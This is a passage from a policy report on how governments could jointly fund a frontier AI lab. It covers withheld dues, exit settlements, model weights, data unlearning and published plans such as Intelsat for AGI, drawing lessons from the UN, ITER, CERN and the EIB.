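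Transferring property in advance is safer than promising money later. If a trust for non-members owned a tenth of the lab's shares from the start, A would have to take those shares away instead of merely failing to pay. The OpenAI Foundation has this kind of protection, although its shares are in a company it also controls. Members could strengthen the arrangement by dividing profits from the first year, however small. Intelsat's members settled accounts every year for decades, and no single settlement was large enough to make leaving worthwhile.

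The lab can also limit how much money any one member could seize. Customers could pay into accounts in several countries, and the lab could distribute the profit every month. If profit were $2.4 trillion a year, A could then seize at most one month's worth, about $200 billion. A could still take the model and sell access itself, but it would need willing customers and, before long, chips and staff from the members it had cheated. It would no longer need those members if the model were good enough to replace their contributions.

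## Late payment, withheld dues and free-riding

Members owe their ordinary dues every year, whether or not a windfall ever comes. The United Nations is the best-documented case of what happens when members don't pay.

### Who owes the United Nations

In late September 2026, member states owed the UN more than $6.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). The United States owed about two-thirds of it. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) puts the American debt at $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. When the UN gave a similar total in May, the American government said the true figure was much lower.

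UN members other than the United States tend to catch up on their dues as the year goes on. In April the United States owed 73% of unpaid regular dues, according to *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. By October, one member owed over 90% of the $1.46 billion outstanding, which was down from $1.87 billion a year earlier (The New Indian Express, *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026)).

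The UN has met the shortage by using up its reserves and cutting its work. By October 2025, it had borrowed all of its main reserve, the Working Capital Fund, and expected to draw on a second that month. A senior official told the UN budget committee that after that it had only the spare cash of closed international tribunals. The UN told peacekeeping missions to spend 15% less and send home a quarter of their troops and police. It also cut its regular budget from $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026, and is abolishing about 2,900 posts. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed another small cut for 2027, but that efficiency gains will not be enough to end the cash crisis.

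An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit members, including those in arrears, with any money it had not spent, even if it had never received that money. Suppose the five-member lab had the same rule and a 40% ceiling on dues, and A withheld its $24 billion. The lab would spend the $36 billion it received and then have to credit members with the missing $24 billion as if it had saved it. A would get $9.6 billion of that credit for money it never paid, and the lab would start the next year $24 billion short even if everyone paid.

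In June 2026 the General Assembly changed this rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns unspent money only if it has the cash. As a result, it will not have to refund about $420 million in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

### How Article 19 works

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two years. The Assembly can let the member keep voting if circumstances beyond its control prevent it from paying. The calculation includes peacekeeping dues, so the threshold for the United States is roughly $4.4 billion.

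In 2026 the United States came close to losing its vote in the UN General Assembly. In August a former UN official, Eugene Chen, expected it to lose its vote in January unless it paid more than it then planned to, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*. On 15 September it paid $725 million towards the regular budget, a few days after paying $102 million for peacekeeping (Arab News' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026)). A UN spokesperson then said it was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027 (RYT9's *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (2026)).

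The rule may well have prompted the payment, although an American official had also linked payments to UN reforms. But a member can stay almost two years behind on its dues indefinitely and keep its vote. Under the same rule, A could owe the lab nearly $48 billion. Article 19 also doesn't affect a permanent member's veto in the Security Council.

Members have been reluctant to apply Article 19 to a great power. The Soviet Union passed the threshold for losing its vote in 1964, after refusing to pay for peacekeeping in the Congo and the Middle East. The United States demanded that the rule be enforced. The Assembly avoided the question by going almost an entire session without formal votes, and the United States dropped its demand in August 1965. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) lists Article 19 among the problems that only member states, which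 include the largest debtor, can fix.

### Members that can't pay, pay late or refuse

Some members want to pay but can't. Iran lost its vote in January 2022 because American sanctions blocked its bank transfers, and got it back within weeks when South Korea paid about $18 million from frozen Iranian funds. The Assembly has repeatedly let Somalia, the Comoros, and São Tomé and Príncipe keep their votes despite their arrears. These exemptions cause little argument, and the United Nations budget committee approved a resolution on exemption requests without a vote in October 2025. The sums are so small that other members hardly notice them.

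Others pay late because of how their national budgets work. UN dues must be paid early in the year, but the American budget year starts in October. The American government also pays some dues about a year late, a practice left over from withholding under President Reagan in the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025). China paid its 2025 dues in full, but only on 29 October (Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025)). If B paid its $24 billion that late, the lab would have to borrow the same amount for about ten months, which at 5% interest would cost it $1 billion a year.

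A government can deliberately withhold dues in several ways. A 1994 American law caps peacekeeping payments at 25% of the budget, although the UN charges the United States 26.15%. On a $5.4 billion budget, the gap adds about $62 million of debt a year. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $563 million it had already approved for dues to international organisations and peacekeeping. The US government also lists $153.4 million of "policy-based withholdings", including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council. These withholdings account for less than 4% of the American debt. In May 2026, Uruguay told the UN budget committee, on behalf of a large group of developing countries, that one member owed a disproportionate share despite being able to pay.

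Withholding has also worked as a bargaining tactic. The United States was close to losing its vote in 1999, when Congress agreed to pay $926 million of arrears in return for reforms. The UN then lowered the American share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%, a cut worth about $100 million a year at today's budget. In 2026 the American government reportedly offered again to pay much of its debt if the UN met certain conditions, including changes to staff pensions. A could try the same at the lab. If it stopped paying until the others lowered its share from 40% to 35%, it would save $3 billion a year.

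A government can also leave. President Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization in January 2025 and out of the Human Rights Council the next month. In January 2026 he told agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. A member that has left owes no new dues, so arrears figures understate how much income these organisations have lost.

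### A missed year at ITER

In December 2007 Congress approved $10.7 million for the American contribution to ITER in 2008, instead of the $160 million the administration had requested. Congress was mainly trying to keep a large spending bill under a limit set by President George W. Bush, and had no particular dispute with the other ITER members. The American team kept its core staff but postponed design work and orders to industry. Congress added $15.5 million in mid-2008 and approved $124 million for 2009.

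The United States kept its seat and its one-eleventh share. The damage was limited because ITER was still preparing its site and would not need the American parts for years. An AI lab that lost a year's money from a member would not have years to make up the shortfall. The case also suggests that a lab can lose funding without the member's government intending it, since the government that signed the agreement had asked for the full amount.

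### Services that members can't do without

Organisations collect money far more reliably when they can withhold something the debtor needs. Airlines pay Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, for navigation services, and some countries can detain the aircraft of those that don't pay. Eurocontrol recovers more than 99% of what it bills. Airlines are easier to pressure than governments, though, because they have aircraft at foreign airports.

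The International Monetary Fund (IMF) offers a closer comparison, although its arrears are unpaid loans rather than dues. It doesn't lend to countries that are behind on their repayments. Greece missed a payment of about €1.5 billion on 30 June 2015, when it badly needed new loans, and cleared its arrears three weeks later with a short-term European loan. Somalia stayed in arrears for more than three decades. Losing access to IMF loans put great pressure on both countries, but Somalia didn't have the money to repay and, for most of that time, couldn't find anyone willing to lend it the money.

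Intelsat's members needed its satellites for their international calls. Its permanent rules automatically suspended the rights of any signatory that was three months late with a capital payment. Nobody had to propose or vote for the suspension, so members could not avoid the decision the way UN members did in 1964.

### Whether small allies free-ride

In the economic model described earlier, small members leave the largest to pay, but at the UN the largest member falls behind on its payments. This is partly because the UN fixes each member's share, while members in the model choose how much to contribute. NATO is a better test of the model because each ally sets its own defence budget.

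Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by their national income in 1964 and by the percentage of it they spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Larger allies therefore tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, as the theory predicted. Jyoti Khanna and Todd Sandler ran similar tests for 1960 to 1992 and found that the pattern largely disappeared after the mid-1960s. Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu, who studied 1999 to 2010, found that it had returned from 2004.

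These economists explain the changes mainly by the kind of defense the allies were buying. In the early 1960s NATO relied on American nuclear weapons, which protected every ally at once. In 1967 it adopted a strategy that required more conventional troops. A Belgian tank division protects Belgium better than it protects Turkey, so small allies had more reason to pay for their own forces. After the Cold War, the allies spent more on distant missions that benefited them all, and many small countries joined. American spending also rose steeply after the attacks of September 2001.

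The United States fought in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan largely for its own reasons, so a high American percentage does not prove that smaller allies were taking advantage of it. In 2015 Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer looked instead at how each ally's spending responded when American and Soviet spending grew. They found widespread free-riding on the United States, but it did not depend on the size of the ally's economy. In 2021 Joshua Alley published a wider test, covering alliances since 1919, and found little general support for the theory.

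Recent NATO figures fit the theory badly. NATO estimates that Poland and the three Baltic states all spent a larger share of GDP on defence in 2025 than the United States did. They are much smaller but close to Russia. Small countries evidently pay when they feel the need themselves. A lab's small members might therefore pay willingly for a model they can't get elsewhere, but much less willingly for safety research that everyone can read.

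### When A withholds $24 billion

Under the 40% ceiling, A owes $24 billion and the other four owe $36 billion together. If A doesn't pay, the others have to pay two-thirds more to keep the lab at full size.

| Member | Normal dues | Dues if A pays nothing | Worth of the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $24 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| C | $6 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| D | $4.8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
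| E | $1.2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

In the earlier model, the extra dues exactly cancel these members' gains from the lab, so they would have no reason to continue for another year. Their parliaments would also have to approve the money within weeks.

If they refuse, the lab loses 40% of its budget. It spends $5 billion a month, so the $36 billion the other four paid in January would run out in early August. A six-month training run that started in April would stop about two-thirds of the way through. The lab could save the partly trained weights and resume later, but it would have to keep paying its leases in the meantime. Computing alone costs $42 billion a year, which is more than the other four have paid, and the lab also has to pay salaries.

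A would be better off as long as it kept its access. The next table uses the earlier model, in which a smaller lab still produces something useful.

| What happens | A's yearly gain | Gain of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays | $36 billion | $24 billion |
| A withholds, the others cover it | $60 billion | 0 |
| A withholds, the lab shrinks, A keeps access | $46 billion | $10 billion |
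| A withholds, loses access and builds its own small lab | $15 billion | $10 billion |

If the shrunken lab produced no model at all, the other four would lose their whole $36 billion.

### What makes members pay

The UN charges no interest on arrears. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, charges 3% at first and 6% after six months, yet some of its members have owed it money for years. At 6%, A would owe another $1.4 billion after a year, but this would have no effect if A isn't paying the original $24 billion. The European Union's rate rises each month a payment is late, and its members nearly always pay. But when the EU billed Britain an extra €2.1 billion in 2014 and Prime Minister David Cameron refused to pay by the deadline, the other governments let Britain pay the following year without interest. Interest helps prevent careless late payment, but a large member can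 often negotiate its way out of being charged.

Losing the vote matters more, especially to small and medium-sized members, but it has worked poorly on the largest. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 2011 because the agency had admitted Palestine. It lost its vote there in 2013 and still didn't pay. It later left, then returned in 2023, when officials cited China's growing influence over matters such as AI rules as a reason. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again. A vote would be worth more in a lab that decides who may use a powerful model, and the lab could suspend a late payer's vote after three months instead of two years. Even then, A might conclude that the others need its money more than it needs a vote.

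Loss of access is the only penalty here that makes A better off paying, because A's gain would fall from $36 billion to $15 billion if it didn't pay. But the lab can't take back weights that A already holds, and it can't easily shut out a member that hosts its data centres or licenses its chips. If A is in that position, the penalty would hardly work against it, though it would still work well against E.

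Advance deposits don't depend on a penalty, because the lab already has the money. The United States asks foreign governments to pay in advance, usually each quarter, for weapons they buy through it. If A deposited six months of dues, the lab would have $12 billion to draw on. Raising that money early would cost A about $0.5 billion a year at 4% interest. The lab would have to keep the deposit in a country where A could not freeze it.

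A reserve fund that all members pay into gives similar protection but spreads the cost to members that pay on time. The UN's Working Capital Fund holds $250 million, which covers less than four weeks of the regular budget. It was designed to cover late payments and has failed when a member stays behind year after year.

Governments could also approve several years of dues at once. This would probably have protected ITER's funding in 2008, and it would help when budgets are late. It gives less protection against a change of policy, since Congress cancelled money in 2025 that it had already approved.

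The lab could borrow against its members' pledges. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation has raised billions of dollars for vaccines this way since 2006, by selling bonds backed by governments' legally binding pledges to pay over many years. The United States is not one of the facility's donors. Lenders offer low interest rates only against pledges they trust, so this approach works worst for the member whose payment is most in doubt.

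The lab would be best protected against losing A's payments if A paid $2 billion a month in advance, kept a six-month deposit with the lab, and automatically lost access to new models 60 days after a missed payment. The lab could then finish a training run even if A never paid again. If A also controls the chips, the other members should assume that the penalty may fail. They could use their own $36 billion for the main training run and every contract the lab can't cancel, and A's money for things the lab can stop at short notice, such as rented chips for extra experiments.

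## What departing members can claim

A member may leave after falling behind on its dues, and one that pays on time can still lose its place in a political dispute. Either way, it leaves behind most of what it paid for. The table covers Britain's departure from two EU projects, Turkey's removal from the F-35 fighter programme, and Russia's exclusion from three research facilities after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The European Investment Bank (EIB) lends mainly to projects in the EU, Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system, and FAIR is a particle accelerator under construction in Germany.

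| Case | Sum at stake | What decided the claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, EIB | €3.5 billion of paid-in capital | Withdrawal treaty | €2.1 billion has fallen due, the rest by 2031 |
| Britain, Galileo | about £1.2 billion | EU security rules | No refund |
| Turkey, F-35 | $1.4 billion | American law | No refund and no jets |
| Russia, CERN | Equipment, including parts worth about 40 million Swiss francs still to come | An agreement that CERN let expire | Equipment stays at CERN |
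| Russia, European XFEL | roughly €300 million | Partners' decision to suspend cooperation | Shares, but no access |
| Russia, FAIR | about €178 million promised | Partners' decision to suspend cooperation | Shares, but no access |

### Britain's two claims on the EU

Britain left the EU and the European Investment Bank (EIB) on 31 January 2020. The *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020) requires the bank to repay Britain's capital in eleven yearly instalments of €300 million and a final one of €196 million. Discounted at 3% a year, the twelve payments were worth about €3.0 billion when the first fell due, so the delay cost Britain about a seventh of its capital. The same treaty returned Britain's share of a smaller EU investment fund in five instalments, which suggests that bargaining determined how quickly Britain was repaid.

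The bank pays Britain nothing beyond the refund. In UK Parliament's *Brexit*, a House of Lords committee estimated that Britain gave up as much as €7.6 billion in profits, interest and dividends, more than twice the refund. The remaining members did not need new cash to replace the British capital. Under the *Decision of the Board of Governors of the European Investment Bank*, the bank converted part of its reserves into paid-in capital in their names, and some of those reserves came from profits earned while Britain was a member.

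Britain also remains liable for loans that the bank approved before Britain left. If the bank has to use its members' paid-in capital to cover losses on those loans, it can deduct Britain's share from the instalments it still owes Britain. Britain may also have to pay in some of the €35.7 billion of callable capital it promised. This liability shrinks as borrowers repay. Britain began losing the benefits of membership long before it left. The bank's lending there fell from €7 billion in 2016, the year of the referendum, to €932 million in 2018, according to the UK Parliament. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) reaffirmed both sides' commitment to the withdrawal treaty in November 2026.

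Britain wanted to keep full access to Galileo's encrypted signal for armed forces and emergency services after leaving the EU. EU rules, which Britain had helped to write, gave non-members no automatic right to it. Britain asked for its money back and got nothing, although a British firm had built the navigation equipment for 34 of the satellites. The government then set aside £92 million to study building its own system, which would have cost £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020. The UK government's *UK Space Strategy* (2026) still has a chapter on building resilient navigation and timing.

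When Britain left the EU, it recovered more from the European Investment Bank than from the Galileo satellite project, mainly because the bank had recorded capital in Britain's name. Britain's money for Galileo went through the common EU budget and gave it no share in the satellites. Dues to a joint AI lab would resemble the Galileo money unless the treaty gave each member a capital account.

### Turkey's stored jets and Russia's shares

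Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002 as a junior partner and planned to buy 100 jets. The United States removed it in July 2019 for buying Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, which American officials feared could gather intelligence on the aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026).

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said in 2021 that Turkey had paid $1.4 billion towards the F-35 programme and that the United States had offered older F-16 fighters in return (Cyprus Mail, *Erdogan says U.S. proposed F-16 sales in return for its F-35 investment*, 2021). The United States replied that it had made no financing offer (Duvar English, *Erdoğan says Turkey will recoup money paid to US for F-35 jets*). Turkey's foreign ministry wanted to rejoin the programme, receive the planes or get a refund, Daily Sabah reported, but five years later it had achieved none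 of these. Six jets that Turkey had paid for were still in the United States in August 2026, according to Semafor's *‘At a standstill’* (2026), and the Pentagon had bought eight others planned for Turkey.

In December 2019, after the removal, Congress made the dispute harder to settle by barring any transfer of F-35s to Turkey until 90 days after the American government certifies, among other things, that Turkey no longer has the missiles. On 1 December 2026, President Trump said Turkey had agreed to give them up and would get F-35s. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye* reports that Turkey wants its original order on the original contract terms. But *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the State Department said its position had not changed, and that nobody had announced where the missiles would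 go. Russia must also approve any transfer of the missiles, so Turkey needs the consent of two rival governments to get what it paid for.

Turkey probably lost more as a supplier than as a customer. The Pentagon estimated that Turkish firms would miss out on $9 billion of future work (Courthouse News), more than six times what Turkey had paid into the programme. Replacing those suppliers would cost the Pentagon $500 million to $600 million, according to Defense One's *Ejecting Turkey from the F-35 Effort* (2019). The programme relied so heavily on their parts that most of the contracts did not end until 2022.

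A partner that chooses to leave the F-35 programme may also have to pay. Canada had promised $550 million over the life of the programme, and a Canadian official told parliament that it would have to negotiate a payment to its partners if it left, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

Russia was never a member of CERN, so it had no dues to reclaim. It had supplied equipment under a cooperation agreement that expired on 30 November 2024. Most of the roughly 76,000 crystals in one detector at CERN's collider came from Russia, and they remain in use. Russia's position is stronger at the European XFEL and FAIR, where it has shares. Under the FAIR convention, published by Law Insider, each state names a body to hold its shares in a company under German law, and the XFEL has a similar structure. Suspending cooperation does not cancel those shares, so the partners may eventually have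 to buy Russia out or readmit it.

ITER kept Russia as a full member. The ITER treaty has no article on expulsion, and the reactor needed parts that Russia was already making. In early 2023, Russia delivered one of them, a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across.

### Leaving ITER and CERN

Since 2017, when the ITER treaty had been in force for ten years, any member except the host has been able to give notice of withdrawal. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year, so a member that gave notice in March 2027 would leave at the end of 2028. It would still owe its whole contribution to construction costs. If it left while the reactor was operating, it would also owe its agreed share of the cost of dismantling the reactor.

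CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) lets members leave without any special payment for the machines, but gives them nothing back. Members could leave after the first seven years, and a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice. If CERN closes, any surplus goes to the countries that are members at that point, in proportion to everything they have paid. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1968, though Spain returned in 1983. Austria announced in May 2009 that it would leave to save about €20 million a year, but changed its mind within two weeks after scientists protested.

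ITER's rule suits a project with one machine and a fixed list of parts, but an AI lab never finishes construction. Suppose the five-member lab defined construction as its first five gigawatts, at $190 billion. C pays 10% of the dues under the 40% ceiling, so it would owe $19 billion in total, whenever it left. If the definition included every later generation of chips, C could never stop paying, even after it left. A ten-year wait to leave would also be very long for a lab whose costs could double every year.

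### Putting a figure on C's share

Suppose C leaves after three years, having paid $6 billion a year, or $18 billion in total. The lab spent 60% of this on hardware, which comes to $3.6 billion at the start of each year, and writes each purchase off evenly over five years. When C leaves, the first purchase is three years old and has 40% of its value left. The second has 60% left and the third 80%. C's part of the book value is therefore

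$3.6 billion × (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8) = $6.48 billion.

| Rule | C receives | Share of what C paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Book value, three-year life | $3.6 billion | 20% |
| Market value, falling 30% a year | $5.5 billion | 31% |
| Book value, five-year life | $6.48 billion | 36% |
| Full refund | $18 billion | 100% |

The lab's accountants could cut C's claim by almost half by assuming that chips last three years instead of five. The treaty should therefore specify how chips are depreciated before anyone knows who will leave.

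Under the five-year rule, C's claim stops growing after four years, at $7.2 billion, because old chips then lose value as fast as C pays for new ones. After ten years of membership, that would be 12% of what C had paid.

The lab could not offer every member a full refund, although that sounds fairer. After three years it would have received $180 billion from its members but would own hardware with a book value of only $64.8 billion. If members began to doubt the lab's future, each would want to leave before the money ran out, like depositors in a failing bank. The European Investment Bank could return Britain's capital because it had lent the money out and expected to be repaid.

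Debts and long contracts can reduce C's claim below zero. Suppose that while C was a member, the lab signed $100 billion of leases it can't cancel. If C remains liable for 10% of them, it owes $10 billion and is due $6.48 billion, so it has to pay about $3.5 billion to leave. The lab might find another tenant for the computing capacity, so a fair settlement would charge C only for losses that actually occur, as the EIB does with Britain.

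C could also ask for chips instead of cash. It would then have hardware to run its models on, but A might have to license the transfer, and the lab would immediately lose a tenth of its machines.

### Copies of the model and returning staff

If C holds a copy of the weights, nobody can verify that it has given the copy back. Even a model with a trillion weights fits on a drive smaller than a phone, so C can return one drive and keep another. Inspectors could check the data centres C declares, but to rule out a hidden copy they would have to search every storage device in the country, and any abroad. The lab could put a different hidden mark in each member's copy, but the marks would help only after a stolen copy turned up.

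Members that want to be able to end a leaver's access should therefore keep the weights on the lab's own servers from the start. If they hand out copies, they can more realistically let a leaver keep using the models it already has and deny it later ones. C's copy would soon lose most of its commercial value, but a model that could help someone build a weapon might stay dangerous for much longer.

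C's engineers also take home what they have learned, including which experiments failed and how to keep hundreds of thousands of chips working together. Contracts can forbid them to take documents or reveal specific secrets, but courts generally let people use their skills in another job. If a tenth of the lab's staff are on loan from C, their departure also hurts the lab. The lab could avoid this by employing people directly, so that they can stay when their government leaves. Similarly, about 500 researchers at Russian institutes lost their access to CERN, but Russians working for institutes elsewhere could continue.

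### Removing one member's data

Suppose a departing member contributed hospital records for training. The lab can delete the files, and an auditor can check its storage, but the records' effect on a finished model is much harder to remove. Training adjusts the same weights for every text, so the records cause small changes throughout the weights, mixed with the changes caused by all the other training data.

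The surest remedy is to retrain the model without C's data. Retraining one model for three months on a one-gigawatt data centre would cost about $2.1 billion, so retraining three would cost $6.3 billion, nearly as much as C's share of the hardware.

Researchers have been looking for cheaper methods, which they call unlearning. The usual approach is to train the finished model a little further so that it does badly on the unwanted data but still does well on everything else. In work presented in 2025, researchers led by Zhiwei Zhang found that these models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. That rose to 83% when the researchers rounded each weight to four bits, a common way to save memory. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that the rounding often undid it. In late 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reported a related weakness. When they trained models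 on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others.

Stronger unlearning methods cost more. In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues took an unlearned model and trained a partly scrambled copy of it to imitate its answers. The lost abilities were then about as hard to restore as in a model that had never seen the data, but this method took 60% to 80% as much computing power as retraining. At that rate, the lab would pay $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion per model, compared with $2.1 billion for retraining. The experiments used small models. C would also still have trouble checking the result, because a model can fail to answer questions about C's records while retaining traces of them.

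The lab could instead plan for data removal before it trains anything. In July 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, presented FlexOlmo, which lets each data owner train a separate module on its own data and attach it to a shared model. The operator can later detach a module without retraining the rest. The combined model scored 41% higher on average than the shared model alone. It had 37 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have. This design would suit C's hospital records, but not data that the lab needs for its main training run. Before contributing data for that run, C should accept that leaving will stop future use of the data but won't change existing models.

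### Deterring exits and reassuring newcomers

In the earlier economic model, the lab is worth $10 billion a year to C, so C gains $4 billion a year by staying. An exit payment of $6.48 billion equals about 19 months of those gains. If C expected the lab to fail before then, it would do better to leave and take the payment. A rule that leavers get nothing removes this incentive to leave.

The same rule can discourage C from joining. Suppose the lab needs three years to produce a useful model, and C sees a 25% chance that it will have to leave just before then. Its expected loss is $4.5 billion if leavers get nothing and $2.9 billion if they get book value. That difference would matter to a government that might lose the next election to opponents of the lab.

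A member that keeps a copy of the weights could also gain by leaving for a year and then returning. Suppose C leaves just after a new model comes out, and its copy provides $7 billion of benefit in the first year and $3.5 billion in the second. Running the copy costs $1.7 billion a year, so C gains $5.3 billion in the first year, more than it would as a member, but only $1.8 billion in the second. An entry payment like Slovenia's at CERN, 1.25 times a full year's dues, would cost C $7.5 billion, which is more than it gained in its year outside.

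The treaty could also treat members that choose to leave differently from those the others expel. A member that chose to leave would give a year's notice and receive its book value in instalments, minus its share of any losses on old contracts. If the others expelled a member that had kept its obligations, they would owe it the full amount at once. Otherwise they might be tempted to expel C after it had paid for the hardware. Turkey's partners had security reasons for removing it, but neither those reasons nor Turkey's payments settled who should get the money. An independent arbitrator should decide whether an expelled member was at fault. The arbitrator should also treat C as expelled if A drives it out by refusing to license its access.

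The instalments matter most when a large member leaves. A's share of the book value after three years would be about $26 billion, and the lab would owe A this money just as it lost $24 billion a year in dues. If the treaty limited all exit payments to $3 billion a year, the other members could probably keep a smaller lab running, and A would wait nearly nine years to be paid in full.

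## Financing plans proposed for joint AI labs

Five published plans describe how governments could finance frontier AI together. Four would create a joint lab or partnership, but none settles what a departing member gets back. Under the fifth, governments and citizens would buy shares in private AI companies and could leave by selling those shares.

### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, Forethought published a plan for an organisation called Intelsat for AGI, with a draft treaty in plain English. In an earlier report, Forethought had preferred Intelsat, the satellite organisation, to CERN as a model because it expected AGI to have mainly commercial uses. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply. They would hire one or more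 existing companies to develop the models, and the organisation would own the results.

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. The table shows what each group would pay if the organisation cost $60 billion a year, every investor paid the same price per share, and countries in good standing received their 10% for free.

| Holder | Equity | Share of costs | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
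| United States | 52% | 57.8% | $34.7 billion |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | 16.7% | $10.0 billion |
| Other governments, companies and individuals that buy shares | 23% | 25.6% | $15.3 billion |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | 0% | 0 |

The United States would pay 58% of the costs for 52% of the profits. Its share of the costs would be higher at first, because the organisation would sell the 23% in stages. Until the first sale, the United States would pay $47 billion a year and the other founders $13 billion.

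A country stays in good standing if it doesn't train frontier models without permission or attack members. Such countries would divide half of their 10% equally and half by population. Suppose the organisation makes a profit of $1 trillion, and 190 countries with 8 billion people qualify. A country of 10 million people then receives

$50 billion ÷ 190 + $50 billion × (10 million ÷ 8 billion) = $326 million,

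or about $33 per person. A country of 100,000 people receives $264 million, or more than $2,600 per person. China would get about $9 billion, less than 0.1% of its economy. The formula is generous to small states that could never train a frontier model and offers very little to the country most able to build a rival. Access to the models and the threat of exclusion from AI-related trade would have to do most of the persuading.

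Votes would follow equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and, in Forethought's summary, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty leaves out the second condition. Without it, the United States could end up making major decisions alone too, because shares held by companies carry no votes. If companies bought the entire 23% and the organisation counted only voting shares, the American share of the vote would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds.

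The United States could block any major decision in either case. The draft treaty counts enforcement as a major decision, so if the United States stopped paying, it could veto any penalty against itself.

Half of the computing power would be in the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, to stop the American government from taking over. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this. It suggests that each founder could instead own a fraction of the chips and destroy only those, which would also limit the damage one member could do by mistake.

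Forethought gives no total budget, but it wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Research computing accounts for $25 billion of the five-member lab's $60 billion annual budget. Tripling the spending on research computing would raise the budget to $110 billion, and a tenfold increase would raise it to $285 billion, of which the United States would owe about $165 billion. Even $285 billion is less than half of what the largest technology companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. But Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and concedes that governments may find it hard to put that much into a single project.

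Forethought presents the whole plan as tentative. It has become more hesitant about the plan since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what people intend.

### A European lab for €35 billion

*Building CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in early 2025, describes a smaller plan for a public European lab. The lab would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join the European countries as founders.

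Most of the money would come from firm commitments by the EU, national governments and private partners such as data centre companies. Countries that host a site might pay for their own infrastructure. The lab would raise more by licensing models, renting out spare computing time, and letting companies fund particular research programmes in return for part of the intellectual property.

The plan doesn't say how the EU, governments and companies would divide the bill, so finance ministries can't calculate what they would owe. If the EU paid half and countries split the rest using CERN's percentages, for example, Germany would owe about €1.1 billion a year, roughly four times its CERN dues. A payment of that size is much easier to imagine than the $5 billion that C owes the five-member lab.

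Licence fees would probably arrive late. The Centre for Future Generations wants the lab to publish its early models for anyone to use, license the weights to selected companies only when a model is too dangerous to publish, and run the most dangerous models itself. Until licensing began, the lab would have little to sell except computing time.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, recommends setting up the lab as a Joint Undertaking, an EU body that can take money from governments and companies and admit some countries outside the EU. EuroHPC has this form and was operating ten months after it was proposed. A new treaty organisation like CERN would take years to set up, and the cost of reaching the frontier could multiply in that time. But EuroHPC had trouble hiring and had only 36 staff in 2023. The think tank attributes such problems partly to hiring rules that EuroHPC chose,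 which a new lab could avoid.

At 2026 prices, €25 billion would buy roughly 0.6 to 0.8 gigawatts of computing capacity, somewhat less than the largest existing AI site has. The European lab's full budget comes to $12 billion to $14 billion a year, about a fifth of the five-member lab's. If a leading lab's annual spending started at $60 billion and doubled each year, it would spend $420 billion over the three years, more than ten times as much as the European lab.

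The Centre for Future Generations argues that the richest lab won't automatically win, citing DeepSeek's success with limited resources. It would reserve at least a quarter of the joint lab's resources for basic research on making AI reliable, some of which doesn't require the largest models. The budget looks large enough for that research but too small to keep the lab at the frontier.

European governments have so far committed much less. The European Future AI Initiative started with a little over €1 billion, about a thirtieth of the proposed sum. The lab would also need more money soon after its first three years, because the plan assumes that chips last four years on average. The Centre for Future Generations points to CERN, whose founders committed for at least seven years. Seven years of spending at the same rate would cost €70 billion to €82 billion.

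Members could suspend a country's votes, restrict its access or expel it for serious breaches, such as passing on technology without permission. The plan doesn't specify whether unpaid dues count as a serious breach or whether an expelled member gets any money back.

### An American-led partnership of allies

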